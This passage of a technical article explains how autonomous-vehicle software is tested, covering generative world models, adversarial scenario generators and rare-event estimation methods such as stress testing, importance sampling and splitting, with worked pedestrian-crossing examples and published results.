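The known limits of the underlying models suggest which errors to look for in generated scenes. Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reported that Genie 3 can invent small details, has trouble with legible text and does not copy real streets exactly. Waymo's adapted version may do better, but if it also has trouble with text, it would be a poor source of tests for Koopman's construction worker, whose sign changes from "stop" to "slow". Google previewed a successor, Genie 4, on October 27, 2026 (Deutscher, *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model*, 2026). Google acknowledges that objects and visual details can still drift over time, according to *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026). At the crossing, a van that grew slightly longer between images would change when the pedestrian came into view.

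The generated data for different sensors must also agree. Suppose the generated pedestrian appears in the camera images 0.3 seconds before appearing in the lidar data. The driving system might wait for the lidar and brake late, and engineers would see the same collision as before, although the generator had caused it. *ZYT-World* (2026) similarly says that any world model for closed-loop tests should produce images that match the real car's cameras in number, calibration and resolution, so that a mismatch doesn't show up as a perception error.

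Generative world models have improved quickly. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), most still worked mainly with images, while production systems routinely combine cameras, lidar and radar. By November, *Apollo World* (2026) had presented a single model for ordinary cameras, fisheye cameras and lidar. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) described a model that generates seven camera views for up to 45 seconds and feeds them to the company's own driving system. Waymo's announcement mentions camera and lidar data but not radar, which its cars also use.

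### Steering a generator towards danger

These generators produce few dangerous scenes unless someone steers them toward danger. The simplest instruction, to make the tested car crash, gives poor results because a generator may learn to have other cars accelerate faster than any engine allows, or to place a pedestrian 3 m in front of the bumper. In a useful scenario, the other road users must move in physically possible ways, and the tested car must have some way to avoid the crash.

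At the crossing, a generator that controls when the pedestrian appears could work like this:

1. It starts with the pedestrian coming into view 25 m ahead of the car.
2. The simulator runs the driving system, which reacts in half a second and stops with 7 m to spare. A program scores the danger as low.
3. The generator tries 21 m, and the car stops with 3 m to spare. The danger score rises, so the generator continues in the same direction.
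4. At 17 m, the car hits the pedestrian at about 3.5 m/s. Instant braking would have stopped it in 12 m, so the scenario passes the check and the testers keep it.
5. At 11 m, no amount of attention would have let the car stop in time. The generator has to move back above 12 m before it looks for more danger.

The useful scenarios for this version lie between 12 and 18 m. For the version that reacts in 0.8 seconds, they lie between 12 and 21.6 m, because a system that reacts more slowly has more crashes that braking could have prevented.

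#### ScenePilot

Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot*, aim directly at this band. Their generator controls a vehicle near the tested car, and it learns by trial and error to solve the problem

maximise *J*_φ subject to *J*_σ ≥ *ε*

*J*_φ adds up the risk to the tested car over the run, with less weight on later moments. A small neural network estimates the risk at each moment and learns from the collisions that occur during training. *J*_σ adds up a feasibility score in the same way. The score is negative when no combination of braking and steering could prevent a crash. Ruan and colleagues change the threshold *ε* during training so that the generator explores scenarios at different distances from the physical limit.

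The feasibility score is adapted from the safe distances in RSS. RSS includes a response time and cautious assumptions about braking, which would rule out many crashes that a good driver could avoid. Ruan and colleagues remove the response time and let each vehicle brake as hard as it physically can. They also give credit for the distance the car could move sideways before impact.

Ruan and colleagues check feasibility at every step because an average over the whole run could hide a few impossible moments. If a scene's feasibility is below the threshold, or will be at the next step, they use the training update only to restore feasibility. Otherwise, they use it to raise the risk.

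They tested the method in CARLA on eight kinds of traffic situation, such as a left turn across oncoming traffic. Averaged over three driving programs, 89.3% of runs ended in a collision, compared with 83.1% for ChatScene, the strongest earlier method in the comparison. But these programs received only four numbers: the distance to the next point on the route, the car's speed, its rate of turning, and whether there was a vehicle in front. With that little information, a driving program can hardly notice a car approaching from the side. In a second test, Ruan and colleagues generated 100 left-turn scenarios against CARLA's built-in Autopilot and then gave them to other driving programs as well. They compared the results with those of an earlier method called KING:

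| Driving program | What it is | Collisions, KING | Collisions, ScenePilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | CARLA's traffic controller | 9% | 11% |
| AIM-BEV | Learned planner with exact scene information | 0% | 15% |
| TransFuser | Learned planner with raw sensor data | 4% | 16% |
| BehaviorAgent | Rule-based driver | 77% | 77% |
| TD3 | Learned driver with four inputs | 20% | 57% |
| SAC | Learned driver with four inputs | 60% | 79% |
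| PPO | Learned driver with four inputs | 96% | 88% |

TransFuser is the closest of these to a real driving system, and it collided in 16% of the scenarios. A commercial system would probably collide less often. Even so, the rise from 4% to 16% supports the method better than the headline figure of 89.3%.

One weakness of the feasibility check is that it ignores the driving system's reaction time. At the crossing, a system that took at least 0.3 seconds to react would need at least 15.6 m to stop, so scenarios between 12 and 15.6 m would pass the check even though the system could not stop in time. Ruan and colleagues report that ScenePilot produces fewer infeasible moments than ChatScene, but they measured this with the same score they had trained the generator to satisfy.

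#### RiskFlow

Li, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *RiskFlow*, concentrate on whether the surrounding traffic moves believably. Their generator produces accelerations and turning rates for the vehicles in a scene. A model of vehicle dynamics then turns these into paths, which discourages sudden sideways jumps. The program ranks the vehicles by how soon they might collide and picks the top few to steer. It adjusts their actions 30 times to reduce

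*L* = 50 *L*_adv + *L*_map

The first term adds up the distances from each steered vehicle to the nearest vehicle that the program is not steering, so reducing it brings the vehicles closer together. The second term penalizes leaving the road. The program plans again after half a second of simulated driving.

Li and colleagues ran the method on 100 scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. When it steered five vehicles, 46% of scenes contained a collision and vehicles were off the road 0.89% of the time. It took about 49 seconds to compute a scene, while the earlier method CCDiff took almost four minutes.

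These collisions are weak evidence about any driving system, because the experiment doesn't specify which vehicle is under test and counts a crash between any two. The danger term may not have caused many of them either. With all steering switched off, the same generator produced collisions in 49% of scenes. Ordinary traffic does not crash in half of all short scenes, so many of these collisions probably come from the generator's own errors. Steering more clearly helped keep vehicles on the road. Without it, they were off the road 2.03% of the time.

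#### PCASim

*PCASim* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns a user's sentence about a traffic situation into a simulation. A program first finds similar examples in a library built from recordings of urban intersections. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, uses them to write a structured description, which another program converts into simulation code. A second vehicle then learns by trial and error to attack the tested car, with rewards for aggressive behaviour.

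Zhang and colleagues use a looser constraint than ScenePilot. They smooth the vehicles' paths to reduce excessive sideways acceleration, and they compare how close in time vehicles come to each other with the pattern in real traffic. The objective doesn't require that the tested car could have escaped. Instead, they freeze the attacker, train the tested car to avoid it, and save the runs in which the car succeeds, which are good evidence that an escape existed.

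A learned driver controlled the tested car in highway-env, a simple simulator with no realistic sensors or detailed vehicle physics. The attacks caused collisions in 70.78% of runs, compared with 62.84% for an earlier method on the same simulator and data. The rate fell to 39.93% after the tested driver trained against the attacker, so many of the original crashes were probably avoidable. It is unclear whether the remaining crashes were due to poor driving or were unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their system reasons too little about traffic rules.

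### Danger against plausibility

Stronger steering tends to produce stranger traffic. Li and colleagues gave each method a danger score, based on the share of scenes with a collision, and a realism score. Both run from 0 to 1, and higher means more dangerous or more realistic:

| Method | Danger, 2 vehicles steered | Realism | Danger, 5 steered | Realism | Danger, 10 steered | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
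| STRIVE | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| CCDiff | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| RiskFlow | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

STRIVE, a method from 2022, becomes the most dangerous and the least realistic as it steers more vehicles. The danger scores exaggerate the differences, because Li and colleagues set 0 and 1 at the lowest and highest collision rates in their experiments. Those rates, worked out from their raw figures, were about 34% and 56% of scenes. When steering ten vehicles, STRIVE caused collisions in about 56% of scenes and RiskFlow in about 41%.

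The realism score combines four measurements. One is the share of time vehicles spend off the road. Another compares their pattern of accelerations and jerks (sudden changes in acceleration) with that of human drivers. The other two are the average and final distances between the generated vehicles and the real ones.

Distance from the recording is a questionable guide to plausibility. At the crossing, delaying a pedestrian who walks at 1 m/s by a third of a second shifts their position by only about 33 cm, but it turns a safe stop into a collision. A pedestrian who changes their mind and walks back behind the van would end up several metres from the recorded position, although people often do this. Scoring a generator by this distance penalises it for producing other events that might have happened, which is the reason for using a generator.

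Smooth motion isn't enough either. A driver who steers gently into the side of the tested car stays on the road and accelerates normally, but hardly anyone does this on purpose. The four measurements don't account for intention or for how often people drive this way. To estimate how often a scenario occurs, testers need its likelihood *p*(**x**) in real traffic, which is much harder to estimate for the rare events they care about.

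Generated images need their own measures. A common one for video, the Fréchet video distance, compares statistics that a neural network computes from real and generated clips. A lower distance means the clips are more alike. *Xiaomi Auto World Model* reports a distance of 64.97, compared with 82.8 for a competing model. The metric compares appearance across many clips, so a generator could score well and still place a pedestrian a metre from where the layout required. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, lists a benchmark which mainly showed that visual quality is not the same as success at a task.

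Some loss of plausibility may be acceptable, depending on the purpose. An unusual scene can reveal that the driving system confuses half-hidden pedestrians with vans, and engineers can then look for the same confusion in ordinary scenes. But implausible traffic makes estimates of how often the car will crash unreliable.

### Shared blind spots

A generator can produce plausible scenes, follow steering well and still miss the situations that matter, especially if it learned from the same data as the driving system. For example, a generator trained on the same data as Koopman's early perception system would rarely have produced people in the bright yellow clothing that the system had trouble with. The driving system would have kept passing its tests, and the engineers would have had no sign that anything was missing.

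Suppose a driving system handles ten rare situations badly because its training data lack them. A generator trained on the same data will probably leave out all ten. A generator trained on other data that include seven of the ten could produce those seven. Training a different model on the same data helps less, because the data still lack all ten.

A separate generator can still use information about the driving system. ScenePilot's risk estimate learns from the tested car's collisions, which makes the search more effective. The danger is that shared training data or shared parts can make both models wrong about the same thing. For example, if both learned from scenes in which nobody had labelled half-hidden pedestrians, the driving system might miss such pedestrians, and the generator might show pedestrians only when they were fully visible, so the tests would not reveal the failure.

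Waymo's setup has some of this overlap because its Driver and Simulator share a foundation model. Genie 3 adds knowledge from outside Waymo's fleet, which should reduce the number of shared gaps. It is hard to say by how much, because the part of the Driver that interprets unusual scenes was trained with Gemini, another Google model that may have learned from some of the same material as Genie 3.

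In the Axios article, Koopman objected to the general approach: "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former adviser to NHTSA, called it "the ultimate in hubris" to both build and validate world models with simulated data. Waymo replied by citing its safety record of far fewer serious crashes than human drivers over 127 million miles. That record is evidence about the cars, but it doesn't show that the generator is accurate, because many other things contribute to it. Waymo wrote in 2025 that no amount of simulation can replicate the range of situations its cars meet when driving on their own.

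Pre-training on general video probably helps most with events that are rare on the road but often filmed. A fleet might drive for decades without meeting a tornado, but people have filmed many of them. The benefit is less certain for ordinary-looking combinations, such as a van parked slightly too close to a crossing on an otherwise empty street, because few people would film or post them. Even if a model can generate almost any scene, people or a search method must still choose which scenes to generate. The elephant in Waymo's demonstration appeared because an engineer asked for one.

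Events since the announcement are consistent with this limit. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that Waymo's cars kept meeting new and unexpected situations as the service spread to more cities. The failures that led California to bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways involved construction zones, which are far more common than tornadoes. Waymo may never have generated the right kind of closure, or it may have generated one that the simulated car handled well. Either way, the ability to generate rare scenes did not ensure that Waymo would find failures in a fairly ordinary one in time.

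## Searching for failures and estimating how often they occur

A generator can produce far more scenarios than anyone can run, so testers need a way to choose among them. The simplest is to draw scenarios at random, each as often as it occurs in real traffic. This requires no guess about where the failures are, and the share of runs that fail is a direct estimate of the failure rate. But it takes a great many runs. If each run fails with probability *p*, the typical relative error after *N* runs is about 1/√(*Np*), where *Np* is the expected number of failures. To get the error down to *ε*, testers need

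*N* ≈ 1 / (*p* *ε*²)

If the car at the crossing hits the pedestrian in 1 of every 100,000 approaches, estimating that rate with an error of 10% requires about 100 collisions, and therefore about 10 million simulated runs.

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Warner, Eddy and colleagues worked with engineers from Torc Robotics to test a commercial driving system for trucks. The truck never collided in 2,000 random simulation runs, which took 26 hours. At that pace, 10 million runs would take about 15 years on one machine. Simpler simulators are faster, but random testing still takes many runs. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Wang, Schlichting and colleagues simulated two cars at an intersection and needed 707 million random runs to collect 1,028 collisions of one kind. Collecting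 these and three kinds that were easier to find took a computer cluster three weeks.

### Adaptive stress testing

In adaptive stress testing, a program controls the disturbances and learns by trial and error, known as reinforcement learning, to produce the most likely run that ends in failure. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, adapted the method from tests of aircraft collision-avoidance systems. They set it up as a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made one step at a time:

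- The state consists of the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrians.
- The action is the disturbance for the next step. It sets how each pedestrian accelerates and how far off the car's measurements of that pedestrian are.
- The transition is one step of the simulator, in which the driving system reacts to those measurements.
- The reward is a score for the step.

The reward has three cases:

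- *R* = 0 if the car hits a pedestrian
- *R* = −10,000 − 1,000 *d* if the run ends without a collision, where *d* is the distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian
- *R* = −log(1 + *M*) at every other step

*M* is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a disturbance is, roughly in standard deviations from the average. A pedestrian who holds a steady course adds no penalty. A disturbance three standard deviations from the average adds a penalty of log 4, or about 1.4, and even a hundred of them add only 139, compared with at least 10,000 for a run without a collision. The program therefore first learns to cause a collision, using *d* as a guide, and then searches for less unusual ways to cause one.

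Koren and colleagues tried this on a car approaching a pedestrian crossing at about 25 mph. A simple driving program controlled the car and ignored pedestrians until they were in the road. The experiment compared two ways of learning, a tree search, which builds up a branching record of the disturbances it has tried, and a neural network:

| Pedestrians | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, neural network | Who was to blame |
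|---|---|---|---|
| One, starting 2 m from the middle of the lane | 491 million | 800,000 | Pedestrian |
| One, starting 4 m from the middle of the lane | 1.85 million | 800,000 | Car |
| Two | 1.61 billion | 1 million | Pedestrian |

The neural network needed less than 1% as many steps as the other method to find a collision in two of the scenarios, but 43% as many in the third. Both methods found the third collision quickly because the pedestrian only had to walk almost straight ahead to be hit. Only that collision was useful, because it showed that the car should watch people before they leave the kerb. In the other two, a pedestrian turned and walked into the car's path.

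### Unavoidable and repeated failures

Finding collisions like these is a known fault of the method. If any collision earns the full reward, the reward does not steer the search toward collisions that the car could have avoided, or toward a second kind of failure once it has found a likely one. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) changed the reward to address both problems.

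To exclude unavoidable collisions, the researchers used the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rules on safe distance and fault. They counted a collision as a failure only if the car had broken these rules for more than a set fraction of the run. They trained one program with the old reward and one with the new, and drew 1,000 runs from each. With the old reward, the car was not at fault in most of the collisions, including one in which a pedestrian walked into its side as it passed. With the new reward, the car had behaved improperly in every collision, and in most of them for over a quarter of the run.

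To discourage repeats, they added a bonus for collisions whose paths differed from those already found. The program divides each path into *n* segments, takes the centre *c* of each, and averages the distances between matching centres:

*D* = (1/*n*) Σ ‖*c*₁ᵢ − *c*₂ᵢ‖

They tested this on a scene with two cars and two pedestrians, where coming within half a metre counted as a failure. Each version of the search returned 25 failures:

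| Kind of failure | Old reward | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Car gets too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Pedestrian gets too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| The two cars get too close to each other | 0 | 6 |

With the bonus, the search found two kinds of failure that the original search had missed, although pedestrians still caused 15 of the 25 failures. Corso, Du and colleagues left combining the two changes for future work.

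Each change could make the search miss failures at the crossing. With a response time of 1 second, the car that brakes after 0.8 seconds is not at fault under RSS, so the search would ignore that collision. The bonus depends on the paths people and cars took, which may not show why they collided. If the driving system mistakes the pedestrian for part of the van in one run and its brakes respond slowly in another, the paths may be almost identical, and the bonus for finding the second fault would then be small.

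### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can estimate a failure rate from deliberately dangerous tests by giving each failure a weight. If *q*(**x**) is the probability of scenario **x** in the tests and *p*(**x**), as before, its likelihood in real traffic, the estimate from *N* runs is

*P̂* = (1/*N*) Σ *I*ᵢ · *p*(**x**ᵢ) / *q*(**x**ᵢ)

where *I*ᵢ is 1 if run *i* fails and 0 if it does not. A scenario that the testers run a thousand times more often than it occurs therefore counts for a thousandth as much. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, as long as *q*(**x**) is above zero for every scenario that could occur and fail.

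Suppose the pedestrian at the crossing steps out late, when the car is already close, in 1 of every 10,000 approaches. Testers make this happen in half of their 1,000 runs. The car hits the pedestrian in 50 runs, all of them with a late step-out. Each of these collisions has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is

*P̂* = 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000. Its standard error is 0.0002 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), about 1.4 in a million, or 14% of the estimate. Random sampling would need about 5 million runs to be this precise. Those runs would also contain about 50 collisions, so the saving comes from reaching the same number of collisions sooner.

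Suppose one of the 500 ordinary runs, in which the pedestrian does not step out late, also ends in a collision. Its weight is 0.9999 / 0.5, or about 2, so it adds 2 / 1,000 = 0.002 to the estimate. This is 200 times what the other 50 collisions add together, and it raises the estimate from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 500.

The formula is working correctly here. Ordinary approaches are so common that even a low failure rate among them matters, but 500 runs are too few to measure a low rate. If ordinary approaches failed once in 100,000 times, the true risk would be about 2 in 100,000. In 99.5% of tests like this one, no ordinary approach would fail, and the testers would typically report half the true risk with a reassuringly small standard error. In the other 0.5%, they would report about 100 times the true risk, which would bring the average across all tests to the correct value.

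Concentrating even more runs on the suspected danger makes this worse. If testers used a late step-out in 999 of the 1,000 runs, a collision in the one ordinary run would have a weight of about 1,000 and raise the estimated failure probability to roughly 100%.

### Learning which scenarios to sample

At the crossing, the testers already suspected that late step-outs were dangerous. When a scenario has hundreds of variables, an algorithm has to find the dangerous combinations first. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, used the cross-entropy method:

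1. Draw a batch of scenarios from the current sampling distribution and run them.
2. Select the most dangerous ones, for example the top 1%.
3. Shift the distribution toward these scenarios, with more weight on those that are likely in real traffic.
4. Repeat, then draw a final batch and calculate the weighted estimate.

The study simulated six cars on a 2 km stretch of Interstate 80 in California, using a traffic model trained on recordings of real highway traffic. It measured danger by the shortest time to collision at any point in the run. The algorithm could vary about 500 quantities, including the cars' starting positions and speeds and 404 weights in the neural network that controlled the surrounding cars. The algorithm learned to box in the tested car and to make the cars behind it drive 20% faster.

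The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random sampling, but the runs needed for learning can cancel out this gain. In an experiment with a driving program that relied mainly on lidar, learning took 500,000 runs, in 100 rounds of 5,000. For the rarest event, 100,000 further runs gave a standard error of 8.9 per million, compared with 14.1 for 100,000 random runs. If the testers had spent all 600,000 runs on random sampling, the error would have been about 4.5 per million. The method did better with a camera-based driving program, which needed only 20,000 runs for learning. The standard error was 18 per million, compared with 46 for the same number of random runs. Counting the learning runs would reduce this advantage but not remove it.

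#### Multilevel splitting and OpenPilot

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, used a method called multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If *f* is a safety margin and *L*₁ > *L*₂ > … > *L*_K are ever stricter thresholds, then

*P*(*f* < *L*_K) = *P*(*f* < *L*₁) × *P*(*f* < *L*₂ | *f* < *L*₁) × … × *P*(*f* < *L*_K | *f* < *L*_K−1)

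At the crossing, testers might start with 1,000 random runs and find that the car comes within 4 m of the pedestrian in 100 of them. They replace the other 900 with slightly altered copies of these 100. They accept an alteration only if the car still comes within 4 m, and they favour alterations that are likely in real traffic. If the car comes within 2 m in a tenth of the new set, they repeat the process with those runs. Five stages with a probability of one tenth each give an estimated failure probability of 1 in 100,000, after thousands of runs instead of millions.

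The method works best when danger builds up gradually. If the driving system normally stops with 7 m to spare but fails to detect the pedestrian in one kind of light, the runs with small margins may not lead the search to that failure.

Norden and colleagues used splitting to evaluate OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system. They simulated highway traffic in varying weather, in runs of up to 10 seconds. The time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds in about 1 in 10,000 runs, which they converted to one failure every 1,250 miles. For the rarest events, splitting reduced the variance of the estimate by up to a factor of ten compared with random sampling. For events more common than about 1 in 1,000, random sampling was more efficient. They also trained a second model on the failures they had found and drew new tests from it. This reduced the variance by a factor of about a hundred compared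 with random sampling that used as many runs as both stages combined.

The figure of 1,250 miles does not describe normal use of OpenPilot, because the simulated version had no radar, although most cars with the system did, and no driver to take over. The threshold also counted some near misses. The kinds of failure were probably more useful to engineers than the rate. They fell into four groups, which combined rain or direct sunlight with a small or large difference in speed between the cars. In one run, sunlight blinded the camera, and the perception software correctly gave a high uncertainty for the position of the car ahead. The planner made poor use of this estimate and accelerated into the car. Testing either part alone would have missed the problem.

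#### Dense reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also choose the sampling distribution, but it learns little from long stretches of uneventful driving. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues removed these stretches from the training data and joined the dangerous moments that remained. In a preliminary experiment, this removed 99.3% of the steps. A program trained on the remaining 0.7% learned to cause crashes, while one trained on the full data did not.

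In the full method, the surrounding cars mostly drive as people do. At dangerous moments, one of them may make a hostile move, such as cutting in, with a probability set by a neural network. The method then weights each crash as in importance sampling, by multiplying the weights for the individual steps. The reward penalises crashes with large weights because a few of these can dominate an estimate, as the ordinary collision did at the crossing.

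In one experiment, Feng and colleagues showed that such a search can mislead testers. When the network trained on runs that followed its own current strategy, it produced more and more crashes, but the estimate of the crash rate was too low. They avoided this underestimate by collecting the training data with a fixed strategy that kept exploring other possibilities.

They counted how many tests each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

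| Test | Random traffic | Dense reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

On the tracks, a real car running the open-source driving system Autoware responded to simulated traffic. *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), an announcement from Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre, says the method can cut test miles by 99.99%, a factor of 10,000, although the headline gives a factor of one thousand. The measured factors were about 900 to 2,400 in simulation and over 100,000 on the tracks. They exclude the runs used for training, but testers can use the same training for several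 driving systems. The trained traffic also worked unchanged on a second simulated driving system.

Feng and colleagues varied the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles, but not the weather. Their estimates apply only to traffic that behaves like their traffic model. With 117 tests, the result depends on the adversary having found every important kind of danger, even more than the result at the crossing does.

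### Predicting failures from weaker versions

The cross-entropy method and splitting both need a margin that shows how close each run came to failure. If testers know only whether a run failed, and the system hardly ever fails, these methods have almost nothing to learn from. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, found another source of information in the earlier versions of a system that training leaves behind, which fail more often:

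1. During training, record the starting conditions of each run, the stage of training, and whether the run failed.
2. Train a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure, *f*.
3. Draw many starting conditions for the final version, run only the one with the highest *f*, and repeat until a run fails.

To estimate the failure rate, the researchers accepted each starting condition with probability √*f*, where *f* is its predicted risk of failure, and weighted the failures to correct for the uneven sampling. The square root keeps conditions with a low predicted risk in the sample. A condition with a predicted risk of 1% gets ten times as many runs as one with 0.01%, instead of a hundred times as many.

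They tested this on a simulated racing car that had to avoid walls and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. For the car, random testing typically needed about 1,000 runs to find a failure, while testing guided by the predictor needed 5. For the humanoid, the numbers were 110,000 and 33. The median reductions in the number of runs were 198-fold for the car and 3,100-fold for the humanoid.

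Estimating the failure rate was much harder. For the car, getting within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence took 750 runs with the predictor, compared with 11,000 random runs. For the humanoid, it took 15,000 runs, compared with 510,000. The predictor reduced the number of runs by factors of 14 and 34, less than it did when searching for a single failure, because a rate estimate has to account for every important kind of failure.

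The approach becomes unreliable if the final version fails in ways that the earlier ones did not. Suppose early versions of the driving system often braked late for pedestrians behind parked vans. The predictor would learn to rate parked vans as dangerous, and the search would soon find the late brake at the crossing. But if an update replaced the perception software and the new version missed pedestrians in low sun on empty streets, the predictor might rate those streets as safe. The search would then seldom test them, and the estimated failure rate would usually be too low.

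Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the predictor and using the estimate from the random tests if they find at least several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it doesn't help with failures too rare for random tests to find. For the humanoid, they also used a predictor that assigns higher risk to conditions unlike any in its training data.

A simpler shortcut is to rerun the situations where earlier versions failed. This often worked well for the humanoid, but one of the final versions had learned to handle every recorded failure and still failed in other situations.

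### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent research has concentrated on finding a variety of failures and on testing stronger driving systems. Several groups use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic samples, here sequences of sensor errors that cause collisions. Wang and colleagues start with random errors, keep the runs that come closest to a collision, train the model on them, and repeat with a stricter threshold. They compared the results with the cross-entropy method and with the collisions from their huge set of random runs. Coverage, from 0 to 1, measures how much of the variety in the random collisions each method reproduced:

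| Where the other car comes from | Collisions in random runs | Cross-entropy: collisions | Coverage | Diffusion: collisions | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same road as the tested car | 1.45 per million | 0% | – | 21.3% | 0.80 |
| Opposite road | 757 per million | 1.30% | 0.48 | 0.48% | 0.90 |
| Road on the left | 21.7 per million | 0.69% | 0.24 | 0.94% | 0.43 |
| Road on the right | 92.5 per million | 1.38% | 0.38 | 1.60% | 0.78 |

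For cars coming from the opposite road, the cross-entropy method caused collisions almost three times as often as the diffusion model but reproduced only about half as much of their variety. It models the dangerous errors as a single cluster, so it keeps sampling from the same region. The diffusion model doesn't have this restriction, but it still missed more than half of the variety for cars coming from the left. The test was also limited to a simple driving program that could only speed up or slow down along a fixed path.

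Diffusion models can also neglect rare kinds of failure. In similar experiments, *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) reports that a single model for all four directions missed failures from some of them, so the researchers trained a separate model for each direction. To find varied failures, *Dynasto* (2026) trains an adversary by reinforcement learning, then varies the starting conditions with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly selects the best candidates and alters them.

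Most of these experiments used simple driving programs. Warner and colleagues instead applied stress testing and a diffusion model to the commercial truck system that had survived 2,000 random runs. In their scenario, another vehicle cut in front of the truck, and the search added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. After 1,000 training runs for each method, they ran 300 tests:

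| | Random sampling | Stress testing | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Runs with a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Average log-probability of the errors in a collision | – | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Computing cost per collision | – | $0.02 | $0.52 |

Stress testing produced far more collisions, but the errors it used were much less likely under the noise model, even though the method is meant to find the most likely failure. Its collisions also followed similar patterns, and some of the errors shifted the vehicle's apparent position in a direction that did not help cause a collision. The reward settings affect the balance between the number of collisions and the likelihood of the errors. In a preliminary experiment, a smaller penalty for runs without a collision reduced the share of runs that ended in a collision from 96% to 45% but made the errors considerably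 more likely under the noise model.

The diffusion model found nine collisions. In four of them, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash, and Warner and colleagues attributed the other five to the planner. The yield, the share of runs that revealed a real failure, was therefore about 1.7%. The researchers did not report the same breakdown for stress testing, so its yield may be well below 94.6%. Torc supported the research, and the experiment covered only one kind of manoeuvre, but it is good evidence that these methods can find failures in commercial software where a modest number of random runs finds none.

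Other work aims to estimate failure probabilities accurately. Importance sampling becomes harder in long runs because the weight of each run is the product of many small corrections. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) therefore makes the sampling distribution depend on the current state of the simulation. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) points out that a traffic model can reproduce ordinary driving well and still get the frequency of crashes wrong. It makes simulated drivers commit human errors and adjusts how often each error occurs until the simulated crashes match real crash statistics.

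*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) used this traffic to test Autoware at Mcity and found about 1,000 times as many crashes per mile as for an average human driver, which would be roughly one crash every 330 miles. Feng and colleagues' figures for Autoware at the same site work out to only about 1.4 crashes per million tests. The software, the route and the traffic model may all have changed, and a test is not the same as a mile, so the gap does not measure improvement or decline. But it is a reason to describe the traffic model whenever a simulated crash rate is quoted.

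### Choosing a method

Testers who want to find any failure can start with a few thousand random runs, which also show whether failures are common enough to need no special method. If those runs find none, stress testing is a good next step because it takes little compute, and a predictor trained on earlier versions of the system may take even less if the records exist. Either way, testers should check whether the car could have avoided each collision, and repeat the search from different starting points so that it doesn't use all its runs on one easy failure.

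Finding the most likely failure requires a believable model of how often disturbances occur. Stress testing rightly searches for that failure, but given the truck experiment, it makes sense to run a diffusion model as well and compare the probabilities of the failures the two methods find. A rough traffic model may be enough to rank a common failure above a very rare one, even if it's too inaccurate to estimate a failure rate.

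Random sampling is the safest way to estimate a failure rate when failures are more common than about 1 in 1,000. For rarer failures, splitting suits systems whose safety margin shrinks gradually, and importance sampling suits cases where testers know or can learn which conditions are dangerous. If full simulations take too much compute, *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (2024) offers a way to combine them with less accurate ones that need less. Testers should report the largest weight any run could have had, because a single failure with that weight might overturn the estimate.

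Many projects will need more than one method. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes finding the likely failure region, concentrating tests there, and then certifying the failure probability. At the crossing, stress testing could reveal that late step-outs are dangerous, and 1,000 weighted runs could measure how much risk they add. For ordinary approaches, testers would need a separate batch of about 300,000 random runs without a collision to show with 95% confidence that no more than one in 100,000 ends in one.

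## Building a separate monitor to judge the driving

If each of those 300,000 runs lasts 10 seconds, one person would need about 830 hours to watch them. Testers therefore leave most of the judging to a monitor. A few lines of code can detect a collision, but it is harder to build a monitor that can determine whether the car drove reasonably, or which part of the driving system made a mistake.

### Inputs and outputs

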